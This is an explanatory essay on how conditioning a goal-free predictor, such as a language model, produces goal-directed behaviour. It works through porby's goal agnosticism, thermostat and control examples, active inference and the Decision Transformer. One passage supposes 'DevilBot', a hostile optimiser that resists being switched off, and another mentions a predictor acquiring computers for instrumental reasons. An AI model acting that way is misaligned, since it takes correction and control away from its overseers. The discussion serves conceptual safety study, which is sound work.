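# How Conditioning Turns a Predictor Without Goals into a Goal-Directed Agent

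## Systems without goals, and what it means to condition them

After the first and longest stage of its training, a language model is a program that continues text. Given the top half of a recipe, it produces something like the bottom half. Given the record of a chess game between two strong players that stops at White's turn, a capable model produces a strong move for White. If someone adds Black's reply and runs the program again, it continues the game. An opponent would be wise to assume that it is playing to win. But the same program makes beginner's mistakes when given a beginner's game, and doesn't play chess at all when given a recipe.

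The text supplied the aim of winning. Since about 2022, a small body of AI safety research has examined how a system can acquire an aim in this way, and which system then has it. These questions also apply to systems other than language models, such as a thermostat, which has no target temperature until somebody sets the dial.

### Predicting, conditioning and pursuing

A predictor takes some information and returns a probability distribution over what is unknown or comes next. A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

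Conditioning means fixing some of the variables, such as an input, a text or a desired result, and letting the system fill in the rest. To illustrate this for the chess player with invented numbers, suppose that one game in ten in the training data comes from strong players, who find the winning move in a certain kind of position nine times in ten, while everybody else finds it twice in ten. With no information about the players, a good predictor gives the winning move a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. If a grandmaster's name is at the top of the record, the probability rises to 0.9. Even without the name, if the record already shows the player finding one such move, the probability that the player is strong rises from 0.1 to 0.09/0.27, or one third, and the probability of the next winning move rises to about 0.43. These probabilities rise because there is more evidence that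 the player is strong, not because the predictor places any value on winning.

In decision theory, a world state is a condition of things outside the system, such as the position of pieces on a board, the temperature of a room or who owns what. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and an agent maximises it by choosing the option with the highest expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few consistency axioms chooses as if maximising such a function. Researchers call such an agent "VNM-coherent". The usual example of incoherence is a cycle of preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a penny for each swap to something they prefer, pays three pence to go round the cycle and ends up with what they started with.

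Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour in the everyday sense as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. But things can make an outcome likely by luck, as when a rock happens to lie across a channel and holds the water back. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, uses a water-blocking rock to argue against definitions that look only at how well behaviour fits an objective. It proposes a counterfactual definition instead, in which agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If blocking the channel somehow made the flood worse, a dam keeper would open the gate, but the rock would stay where it is. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and words it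 so that the system has to be aware of the changed influence, which seems fair, since nothing can adapt to a change it can't register.

As a working test, behaviour is goal-directed if it brings about the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances, and if it would change if its effects were different.

### Simulator and character

The vocabulary for cases like the chess game comes largely from "Simulators", a 2022 essay by a researcher who writes as janus. Janus thought that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, fitted badly into the older picture of advanced AI, in which training produces an agent with a goal. The same model will continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter, and will stop writing as either one when the scene changes. So janus separated the simulator, which is the model that produces text under any condition, from the character (janus's word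 is "simulacrum"), which is what the model produces under one particular condition. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pencil in an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student. In the same way, knowledge, mistakes and goals belong to the character rather than the simulator.

The distinction between a predictor and the character it simulates relies only on the difference between a function and the same function with one of its inputs fixed. Some readers rightly complained that "it was simulating someone who would say that" explains nothing about how the model works inside, but the distinction doesn't depend on such an explanation.

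### Goal agnosticism

Another pseudonymous researcher, porby, identified goal agnosticism, the property of simulators that matters most here, and tried to define it in terms of preferences. In porby's *FAQ* (2023), goal agnosticism has two requirements, one about preferences and the other about random samples of behaviour.

The preference requirement is that the system "cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about external world states". For example, an ideal predictor, as porby describes it in *one path to coherence conditionalization*, has no unconditional preference for wealth. It will continue a story in which somebody makes money and a story in which somebody loses it, each as the text calls for, and no ranking of world states by wealth explains both. The predictor can still count as a VNM-coherent agent whose behaviour maximises a utility function, but that function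 is "strictly over the model's own outputs, conditional on inputs". It scores each continuation based on the text that came before, rather than on whether anyone makes money.

A preference that is outweighed by a bigger one is still unconditional. In the discussion under the *FAQ*, porby imagines someone who values bread at −1, cheese at 100 and garlic at 1,000. This person chooses garlic bread (999) over cheese (100), but still dislikes bread. By the same reasoning, a model that avoids experimenting on humans even when its prompt tells it to do so has a preference about the world, and to that extent is not goal-agnostic. Porby does not think that every such departure is dangerous, and would be fairly relaxed about a few preferences that every human shares. The definition still excludes them, because it requires a model to have no goals, including good ones.

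Nor does an ideal predictor want to predict well. A system that wanted accurate predictions might acquire computers to make more of them, or change the world to make it easier to predict. That would be instrumental behaviour, which is action taken because it helps reach a further goal. An ideal predictor narrows down what comes next and has no further goal. (Why training might produce such a system, rather than one that wants to score well, is a separate question.) For the same reason, a goal-agnostic system is not an optimiser that only needs a user to supply its goal. Porby expects strong predictors to do a lot of optimisation internally, but this optimisation is part of how they predict, and it does not search for actions that would bring about whatever a user writes down.

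The sampling requirement is that a random stretch of the system's behaviour, produced without steering, must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the outside world that resist correction. Porby takes "negligible" to mean far below one in a thousand, and compares it to the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint. A random guess matches a given fingerprint about once in 10^77 tries. A sampled story about a person wondering what to have for lunch is harmless, but a sample that amounts to a brilliant scientist bent on destroying the world clearly violates the requirement, because the process itself is then dangerous and isn't just describing something dangerous.

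Porby treats the preference requirement as a yes-or-no matter and allows that "negligible" comes in degrees.

### A switch between two bots

The sampling requirement matters because it excludes systems that would otherwise qualify. The *FAQ* gives a deliberately bad example, a box containing two bots and a switch. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to output whatever sequences lead to the worst possible outcomes. InertBot runs when the switch points left, and DevilBot runs when it points right.

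DevilBot on its own has strong preferences about the world, but the box has none that hold in both switch positions. With the switch to the left, the box has no preferences about outcomes, so turning it on does not by itself create an agent with goals. The box therefore meets the preference requirement, but it is still dangerous, because once somebody has flipped the switch to the right, DevilBot will probably not let them flip it back. If InertBot were replaced with a second devil whose aims are the exact opposite of DevilBot's, the two positions would still share no preference, and the box would be dangerous in both.

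The sampling requirement closes this gap. If a switch has two positions and one of them is DevilBot, a blind flip produces DevilBot half the time, which is not negligible. Porby then compares a language model to a switch whose setting is the model's entire input text. The *FAQ* suggests picturing 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot, so a blind flip will not find it. Even a setting that yields a story about DevilBot would not count, because the output would have to be DevilBot itself acting, choosing its words for their effects.

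The figure of 10^500 is an illustration. Nobody has counted the settings of a real model or the share of them that produce a capable and hostile optimiser, and porby says that no small experiment could prove future language models goal-agnostic, though one could give evidence against it. The illustration also assumes a random flip, whereas people write prompts to get something done or to see what breaks. The sampling requirement rules out producing a hostile optimiser by accident, but it doesn't specify how hard a dangerous setting must be to find on purpose. Porby accepts this, and allows that a system could satisfy the definition and still be very fragile to use.

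Breadth doesn't make good behaviour easy to find by chance either. Porby estimates that a setting chosen at random is about as likely to produce a perfectly benevolent "AngelBot" as a DevilBot, give or take thirty orders of magnitude. A model with that many settings does something useful because a person has picked the setting. According to the *FAQ*, a useful setting is not hard to find, because a strong predictor can infer a lot from a short text. A few lines of conversation imply many conditions about who is speaking, in what language, and how seriously.

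### Fixing one input of a function

We can write a system that takes a condition c and a situation x as a function f(c, x), which returns an output or a probability distribution over outputs. Fixing c gives a new system, f_c(x) = f(c, x), whose only input is the situation.

For the box with the switch, c is the switch's position, and f_right is DevilBot. For a thermostat, c is the dial setting, x is the room temperature, and the output turns the heating on or off. When asked about this case, Porby called the thermostat goal-agnostic "in an uninteresting way", and added that a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not goal-agnostic. For the chess model, c is the part of the text that establishes who is playing, and x is the current board position.

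The system f has an unconditional preference if there is a single utility function U over world states that f_c acts to make high for every c. A conditioned system f_c has a goal if there is some utility function U_c that it acts to make high, even if U_c fits no other c. An unconditional preference is a much stronger condition, and it is the only one of the two that goal agnosticism's preference requirement rules out, so f_c can have a goal that f lacks.

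The working test can show whether the chess player in the text has a goal, provided that one is careful about which words belong to c and which to x. Suppose c establishes a strong player who is trying to win, and x contains the position and the rules in force. Now suppose the rules in x are changed so that the player whose king falls wins. If the moves change to suit the new rules, the behaviour depends on its effects and counts as goal-directed. If the model keeps producing fine attacking moves, it was only imitating strong games. Porby seems to expect something in between. The *FAQ* accepts that one predicts the output better by expecting decent chess moves than by expecting terrible ones "or jambalaya recipes", and that the character can usefully be said to have preferences about the board. But it suggests that the simplest account of the character may be an odd sort of machine for reproducing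 a game log, with no deep attachment to victory. On this account, the model infers how much skill the record calls for and plays at that level.

A conditioned predictor that plays chess would differ from a program whose only purpose is never to lose. Porby imagines such a program with unlimited computing power, searching every available sequence of actions for the one that minimises its chance of losing to a human. Both systems beat the human. But the searching program might also do other things along the way, because its objective doesn't rule them out, whereas the conditioned predictor stays within what the record of a chess game would contain. Two systems that perform equally well on one task can behave differently everywhere else, so winning at chess doesn't show which kind of system is playing.

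### The objection that everything has a utility function

A familiar objection to Porby's claim that a goal-agnostic system is best described by a utility function over its own outputs is that every system has such a function. Suppose a robot's motors are wired to a random number generator, so that it only twitches. Let h be the history so far and a the next action, and set U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot would in fact do after h, and 0 otherwise. (A careful version gives the robot nothing for ever after its first deviation, so that it cannot gain by deviating now and collecting more later.) The robot maximises U perfectly, and DevilBot perfectly maximises a U defined in the same way from its own actions.

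The construction also appears in a debate that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, started over whether coherence makes an AI system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly says that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others.

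In *one path to coherence conditionalization*, porby points out that even an agent whose preferences cycle from A to B to C and back to A can become coherent by moving the cycle into a utility function over outputs given inputs. The agent then satisfies the axioms but still pays three pence each time it goes around the cycle. If fitting a utility function over outputs were enough for goal agnosticism, the label would apply to everything and so be useless.

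Porby replies in the *FAQ* that a system is not goal-agnostic if its behaviour fits a description in terms of unconditional preferences about the world, even if it also fits descriptions that leave out the outside world. A human being's behaviour would fit some enormous table of responses to inputs, but it also fits wanting food, company and to avoid being burned, so human beings are not goal-agnostic. An ideal predictor is goal-agnostic only if every description in terms of such preferences fails to fit its behaviour under at least one condition.

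This answers the objection as stated, but a critic can extend it. A system's outputs are part of the world too, as marks on a screen or voltages in a wire. Suppose U ranks whole histories of the world and puts at the top every history in which each input is followed by the output that f would give. Then the ideal predictor has an unconditional preference about the world, as does the twitching robot, and nothing is goal-agnostic. Porby's wording can exclude this U, but only if two parts of it are read strictly. The preferences have to be about "external" world states, which excludes the record of the system's own inputs and outputs. The system also has to be "best described" by its conditional utility function, which porby glosses as that function being one of the simplest ways to describe it. "Continues any text as its source would" is a short description. A ranking of histories that reproduces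 every continuation is longer, because it has to contain that same description and apply it to histories of the world.

Simplicity is a matter of judgement, however, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this judgement is unavoidable. Every system with inputs and outputs can be explained as if it had a goal, so picking out the meaningful goals takes a further commitment, which the paper claims is an arbitrary choice of reference point for nearly all systems. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the cases at hand, because one can fix a utility function U in advance and see how much it predicts. MacDermott (2024) constructs a measure based on this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It predicts how a system optimising U would behave, then scores how well that prediction matches what the system does. If U is "wins at chess", one would expect a model to score well when continuing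 a grandmaster's game and very poorly over all the texts it might continue. Whoever applies the measure still has to choose U and decide what counts as the system.

The counterfactual half of the working test leaves less room for redescription because it calls for an experiment. The experimenter changes what the system's outputs do in the world, lets its inputs show the change, and checks whether its outputs change in response. The robot driven by the random number generator keeps twitching as before, while a character with a goal adjusts its actions to keep pursuing that goal. An ideal predictor changes its output only as far as the new input makes a different continuation likely, provided that its output does not affect what it is predicting.

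## Fixing a target state in a simple control system

A heated room is simple enough that one can work through every step from predicting an outcome to pursuing it by hand. As an illustration, suppose that the temperature of a room one time step from now is

T_next = T + 0.1(T_out − T) + u

T is the current indoor temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, and u is the heating, in degrees per step. The middle term is the heat loss in each step, which is a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 18 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors, and the heating is off (u = 0), the equation predicts that the next indoor temperature will be 18 − 1.3 = 16.7 °C.

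If we now fix the next temperature at 20 °C and solve the same equation for u, we get 20 − 16.7 = 3.3 degrees of heating. We have changed only which variable we supply and which we solve for. We also chose the 20 °C target, which isn't part of the equation. A target of 10 °C gives u = −6.7, which would require a cooler.

### From an answer to an action

The number 3.3 affects the room's temperature only if something passes it to a heater. If a wire does this, the room reaches 20 °C. The room would still cool to 16.7 °C if a landlord only used the number to estimate a fuel bill.

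The solver must also vary only what the system controls. If we set u = 0 and leave T_out free, the equation still gives a room temperature of 20 °C when T_out is 38 °C. This correctly explains how the room could reach 20 °C with the heating off, but it is useless for choosing an action because the heater can't change the outdoor temperature.

The same mistake is harder to spot when the solver works with probabilities and treats the weather and the heating as two independent, normally distributed unknowns. T_out has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, which shifts the next room temperature by about one degree either way, and u has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Conditioning on 20 °C means accounting for 3.3 degrees more than expected. Both unknowns contribute equally to the spread, so the most probable explanation divides the 3.3 degrees evenly between them, with 1.65 degrees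 of heating and an outdoor temperature of 21.5 °C. If the heater supplies only 1.65 degrees when it is 5 °C outside, the room reaches 18.35 °C. Learned models can go wrong in the same way, by attributing a good result partly to luck. Fixing T_out at its measured value prevents the mistake. If nobody has measured it, the solver can treat the heating as an intervention, a variable set from outside whose value is no evidence about the weather, and choose the u that brings the expected temperature to 20 °C, which is again 3.3.

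### Measuring and solving again

The answer 3.3 also depends on using the right value for the heat loss. Suppose somebody opens a window and the loss doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Without heating, the room would fall to 15.4 °C, so the correct u is 4.6.

A controller that planned every step beforehand, using the old heat-loss figure, heats by 3.3 in the first step and by 1.5 in every later step, which would balance the old heat loss at 20 °C. With the window open, the room reaches 18.7 °C after the first step, falls to 17.5 °C after the second, and then drifts towards 12.5 °C as the controller keeps following its original plan.

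Another controller has the same wrong figure for heat loss but measures the temperature after each step and solves the equation again. It settles at about 18.6 °C, which is still 1.4 degrees short because it underestimates the loss at every step, but the error stops growing. The controller does better if it also uses its prediction errors to correct the loss figure. After the first step it expected 20 °C and measured 18.7 °C, which is what a loss of 0.2 would produce. With the corrected equation, it heats by about 4.0 and reaches 20 °C in the second step.

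In model predictive control, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. Planning ahead matters most when the heater is weak. Suppose the window is shut again, u can't exceed 2, and the only fixed target is 20 °C four steps from now. The solution is to heat in all four steps, at close to full power. A controller that waited until the last step to heat could reach at most 15.5 °C. No temperature was fixed for the first three steps, so the early heating is instrumental behaviour, and it results only from solving the equation for a distant target.

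A plain thermostat, by contrast, keeps a room near a set temperature without a predictive model. Suppose it switches on a heater that adds 4 degrees per step whenever the room is below 20 °C and switches it off otherwise. The room soon stays between 18.5 and 22.5 °C with the window shut, and between 17 and 21 °C with it open. The thermostat contains no figure for the heat loss, so it has nothing to correct when opening the window doubles that loss. It relies only on its designer's assumption that switching on the heater warms the room. If an installer wired it to a cooler by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room. It therefore compensates for disturbances but doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change, which is one reason people disagree about whether a thermostat counts as an agent.

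### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives an account of purpose that covers both thermostats and animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

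The essay counts active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admits that this definition is vague. A clock moves in an orderly way but not towards any final condition, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism moves towards its target. The essay makes the idea more precise using negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. In the room, that gap is 20 − T.

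On this account, purpose doesn't require the future to cause the past. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the idea of purpose had fallen into disrepute mainly because it seemed to require this. The heater responds to the present gap between the room's temperature and the dial's current setting of 20 °C, and that setting has its effect whether or not the room ever reaches 20 °C.

The essay's examples closely resemble the controllers above. A snake's strike at a frog may be too fast to correct on the way, like the plan computed once. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, like the thermostat. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, as a predictive controller would. All three are purposeful in the essay's account, because some signal from the goal is needed at some time to direct the behaviour.

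Feedback can also prevent a system from reaching its goal. Suppose a controller heats or cools the room by twice the current gap. Starting from 18 °C with the window shut, the temperature goes to 20.7, 17.7, 21.0 and 17.4 °C, and the swings keep growing because each correction overshoots by more than the last. The essay describes a light-seeking machine that misses its target in this way, and compares it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing wider and wider as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

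### The good regulator theorem

The thermostat regulates a room without predicting anything. A well-known result in cybernetics seems to rule this out, but what was proved is much narrower than the conclusions drawn from it. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concludes that anyone designing a regulator has to build a model, and that the brain must model its environment too.

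Their theorem concerns a system S whose events vary at random, a regulator R that responds to them, and an outcome Z that R and S jointly determine. They call regulation successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives one definite response to each event in S, which means that R is a function of S.

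The room example illustrates the proof. Suppose every step starts at 18 °C, and the outdoor temperature is 5 °C on half the days and −5 °C on the other half. Reaching 20 °C takes heating of 3.3 on the milder days and 4.3 on the colder ones. If a regulator always uses 3.3 on the milder days but picks 3.3 or 4.3 with equal probability on the colder ones, the room ends at 20 °C three times in four and at 19 °C otherwise, an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Using 4.3 on every cold day brings the entropy to zero. In general, if a regulator randomises between responses that lead to different outcomes for the same event, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability to the outcome that is already more likely overall. An optimal regulator therefore randomises only between responses with the same outcome. It can always use the same one for a given event without raising the entropy, which makes its response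 a function of the event.

Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators may be equally successful, though "unnecessarily complex", so the word "every" in their title is too strong. Their measure of success also doesn't depend on whether anybody wanted the outcome. The post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, on the forum LessWrong, repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F, or about 177 °C. This counts as good regulation because the entropy is very low. In our example, heating by 5.3 on milder days and 6.3 on colder ones gives a steady 22 °C, and the theorem does not distinguish this regulator from the one that gives 20 °C.

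The theorem's sense of "model" is weaker still. As the post points out, a function of S may give the same response to every event, and it would be odd to say that such a regulator models anything. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this notion of an internal model covers systems that use no such model, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need one. That seems right, because the proof relates a regulator's responses to events in the system but does not show how the regulator produces those responses.

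In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that every good regulator has a model, using a different definition of "model". Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently with what it senses. They call something a good regulator if, from some starting states, it keeps the combined system of regulator and surroundings inside a "good set" of states forever, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C.

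With the window shut and a good set of 18 to 23 °C, an observer can interpret the thermostat above as believing that the room is between 18.5 and 20 °C while the heater is on, and between 20 and 22.5 °C while it is off. Each switch changes the attributed belief in the right way. But these beliefs belong to the observer's description as much as to the device, and they can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which they can interpret as always believing that everything is in order. A regulator's success therefore doesn't show that it contains a predictor, just as the heat equation's accuracy doesn't show that it has a goal.

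### Holding a prediction fixed

In the examples so far, the target and the prediction were separate numbers. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed a theory called active inference in which a prediction about the system's own senses serves as the target. According to *The Anatomy of Inference*, when signals from a muscle don't match what the brain expects, the brain can either revise the expectation or use the error to drive a movement that makes the signals match.

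Suppose a heating system expects its thermometer to read 20 °C, but the thermometer reads 18 °C. The system can learn from the error by lowering its expectation to 18 °C, which leaves the room cold, or it can keep the expectation and run the heater until the room reaches 20 °C. Porby's ideal predictor would only revise its expectation, while an active inference system is designed to do both.

A small formula shows why something has to stay fixed. Let s be the thermometer reading and μ the system's estimate of the temperature, and suppose that it trusts the thermometer and its prior expectation of 20 °C equally. In this simple case, up to a constant, the quantity that it minimises is

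F = (s − μ)²/2 + (μ − 20)²/2

Friston calls F free energy. It is an upper bound on surprise, meaning how improbable the system's sensations are under its model. When s is 18, the lowest F that any estimate can give is 1, at μ = 19. Heating can lower F further by raising s, and F reaches zero when s and μ are both 20. But if the system could also change the 20 in the formula to 18, it could bring F to zero immediately and would never turn on the heater.

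Applied to movement, this means that the brain sends the muscles predictions rather than commands. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) proposed that signals descending from the motor cortex predict what the body will feel as it moves. In the version set out in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025), cells in the spinal cord compare the predicted signal with the one arriving from the muscle, and the muscle contracts in proportion to the difference, weighted by the confidence of the prediction. The reflex works like a thermostat whose setting the brain keeps changing. Active inference leaves it to the reflex to work out the command needed for a desired result, whereas optimal control theory, a rival account, adds an inverse model to compute that command, as we did when we solved for u.

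Parr and colleagues support their account with neurological disorders. If the brain overstates its confidence, for instance, reflexes should become too brisk, as they do in patients with upper motor neuron damage. This evidence is consistent with active inference but doesn't rule out other explanations. Researchers in a related tradition attribute stiffness after a stroke to a shifted set point, and Parr and colleagues regard most of the competing theories as largely compatible.

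According to *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023), a modeller has to define which states the agent prefers, or the agent has to learn them, because the theory doesn't provide the target. The way the preference is defined affects how far ahead the agent has to plan. In the paper's example, an agent needs eight steps to cross a grid. It has to plan all eight to find the best move if the preference picks out only the final square, but planning four steps ahead is enough if the preference also ranks the squares along the way.

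### The dark room

If living things act to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing surprising happens in it. But they don't. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects as well as on what it senses. An unheated room that stays at exactly 5 °C gives constant readings, with an entropy of zero. But if a system expects 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, each reading is fifteen standard deviations from the expected value, and the system remains surprised for as long as it stays there. An animal adapted by evolution to a rich and changing environment likewise finds a dark room surprising and leaves, whereas animals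 that live in caves expect the dark.

The reply removes the paradox, but Thornton, the information theorist, objects that the principle is true by definition if we may credit an agent with whatever expectations make its behaviour unsurprising. If we allow no such expectations, he says, the principle has content but predicts that animals will behave very stupidly. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, writing that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist". Clark, the philosopher, finds the principle "a little bit too accommodating" as an explanation of the human mind.

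As with utility functions, the worry is weaker when the target is named in advance, because the claim that a system expects 20 °C can be tested on a cold day. But the general principle cannot explain why the target is 20 °C. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents that have preferences from those that don't. An agent that minimises free energy without preferences only brings its beliefs into line with the world, like a laboratory volunteer judging which way some dots are drifting. One with preferences also seeks out the states it prefers.

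A fixed expectation may not explain why animals explore, since it might only make them hold on to what they have. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent minimising its prediction error over the long term will act out of curiosity, because what it learns now prevents errors later. For example, a heating system that lacked an accurate estimate of its heater's strength could reduce later errors by running the heater for one step in a room that was already warm enough and measuring how far the temperature rose.

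## Conditioning a learned model of behaviour on a desired result

We needed an equation for the room to solve for the heating. For most tasks nobody has such an equation, but there may be records of what people or machines did and how it turned out. People can also use a model trained only to predict those records to choose actions, by entering the result they want and having the model predict the action.

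The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number called a reward at each step and usually changes its behaviour to collect more. The total reward over a sequence of actions is called the return. In 2019, papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and by Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed treating the problem as prediction instead. In the version discussed here, the model trains on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, and learns to predict each action from the state and the return that followed. Training doesn't favour high returns, because it rewards the model equally for predicting a blunder in a game that ended badly and a good move in a game that ended well. The preference for a good result enters only after training, when someone gives the model a high return as input.

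### Reweighting recorded behaviour

Let p(a | s) be the probability that whoever produced the records takes action a in state s, and let R be the return from that point on. We can write the probability of seeing both a and R in two ways, as p(a | s) p(R | s, a) or as p(R | s) p(a | s, R). Setting these equal and dividing by p(R | s) gives

p(a | s, R) = p(a | s) p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

By Bayes' rule, p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) p(R | s, a), because the denominator, p(R | s), is the same for every action. Here p(a | s) is how often people in the records took action a in state s, and p(R | s, a) is how often the return R followed when they did.

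Suppose couriers take the main road on 80% of trips and arrive on time on 30% of those. They take a back road on the other 20% and arrive on time on 90% of those. If we condition on arriving on time, the main road gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the back road 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the probability of the back road rises from 20% to 43%. If we condition on arriving late, it falls to about 3%. A model that chooses roads with the on-time probabilities arrives on time on 56% of trips, compared with 42% for the couriers, but it still takes the worse road on most trips because it reproduces the choices of couriers who happened to be on time and doesn't search for the best route.

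The desired result can be a goal state instead of a return. *RvS* (2021) treats the two as versions of one method, in which a policy learns to act given some outcome. The result can also be a list of returns. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a list in the formula above, so that a user can set separate levels for safety and performance.

Porby argues for keeping such conditions separate in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. Suppose a model learns from answers scored for niceness and correctness, but sees only the sum of the two scores. Asking it for a high total doesn't specify how much of each the answer should have. A model that sees both scores has to learn the difference between them to predict the training answers well. Someone can then ask it for niceness of 0.9 and correctness of 0.05. Porby imagines it responding with a cheerful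 explanation that dolphins have no technological civilisation because they can't swim.

### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), the best-known system of this kind, trains a network with GPT's design on sequences with three entries per time step: the return still to be collected (the "return-to-go"), the state and the action. If a recorded run has rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The network receives the last few dozen steps at most and learns to predict each action from the entries before it. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action has to depend on future results.

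When the model is in use, the return is not yet known, so the user enters a target, such as 3. The model outputs an action, and the game produces a new state and a reward. If the reward is 1, ordinary software subtracts it from the target, enters 2 as the next return-to-go and runs the model again. This repeats until the game ends. A lucky reward early on therefore lowers the target for the remaining steps. The loop aims for a total of 3, whereas a program that maximised reward would collect as much as it could.

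Chen and colleagues compared the model with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a strong conventional method, and with plain imitation of all the recorded behaviour. In the Atari video games, random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. In the tasks with simulated walking and running robots, an expert scores 100. Key-to-Door is a small puzzle in which reaching a door earns a reward only if the player picked up a key two rooms earlier. Its score is the percentage of successful attempts.

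| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Walking and running, average | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL on the robot tasks is doubtful, because a comparison published a year later gives CQL a score of 77.6 on the same tasks and the Decision Transformer the same 74.7 as before. In Key-to-Door, the training data were 10,000 runs of random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time, yet the conditioned model succeeds in nearly 95% of runs. However, imitating only the successful runs did equally well, at 95.1%, so conditioning on success had much the same effect there as discarding the failures. On Atari, where Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available data,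 discarding the weaker runs hurt performance badly. A model that imitated the best 10% of the Breakout data scored only 28.5, so the Decision Transformer must have learned something useful from mediocre play.

Chen and colleagues also varied the target return. On Pong and two of the robots, the model's return almost matched the target, even when the target was low. This is good evidence that the trained network has no unconditional preference for points, since a system with that preference would not score poorly when asked to. Porby compares the return-to-go to a skill level in chess, and contrasts a model conditioned on it with one that learns a single policy for maximising reward.

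The model relies on the history as well as the target. When it could see only the current step, its Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier moves help the network to identify which of the recorded players it is continuing, much as one winning move in our chess record made a strong player more likely. (Reading its own actions as evidence about a player can also lead a model astray.)

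It is less clear that the conditioned model passes the other half of our working test, which is whether its behaviour would change if the effects of that behaviour changed. If somebody swapped left and right on the Pong controls, the model would probably keep pushing the paddle the wrong way until somebody trained it on new records, because all its training records come from games with normal controls. In this respect it resembles the thermostat wired to a cooler, although it handles far more varied disturbances.

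### Filling in the middle of a path

If the aim is to reach a particular place, one can fix that place instead of a return. Janner, Du and colleagues did this with Diffuser in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). Diffuser is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, it learns to predict random noise added to recorded paths. To generate a new path, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually over many rounds.

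Diffuser represents a path as a table in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. To plan a route, it writes the current position into the first column and the goal into the last, and restores both after every round of denoising. The network adjusts the columns in between until they form a consistent path. Image generators fill in missing parts of a photograph in the same way.

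Diffuser has to generate all the steps at once because the first step depends on where the path must end, and a model that generates the steps in order hasn't reached the end yet. The Decision Transformer can generate them in order because it places the desired result at the front of the sequence.

In one set of tests, the training data showed a controller wandering between randomly chosen places in a maze. With a fixed goal, Diffuser averaged 119.5 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100, while Implicit Q-Learning, the best conventional method in the comparison, averaged 47.0. Janner and colleagues then moved the goal at the start of every run. Diffuser needed no retraining, because the network had learned how to get around the maze and the goal was supplied from outside, in the last column. It averaged 129.4, while the conventional method, adapted to handle changing goals, dropped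 to 16.9.

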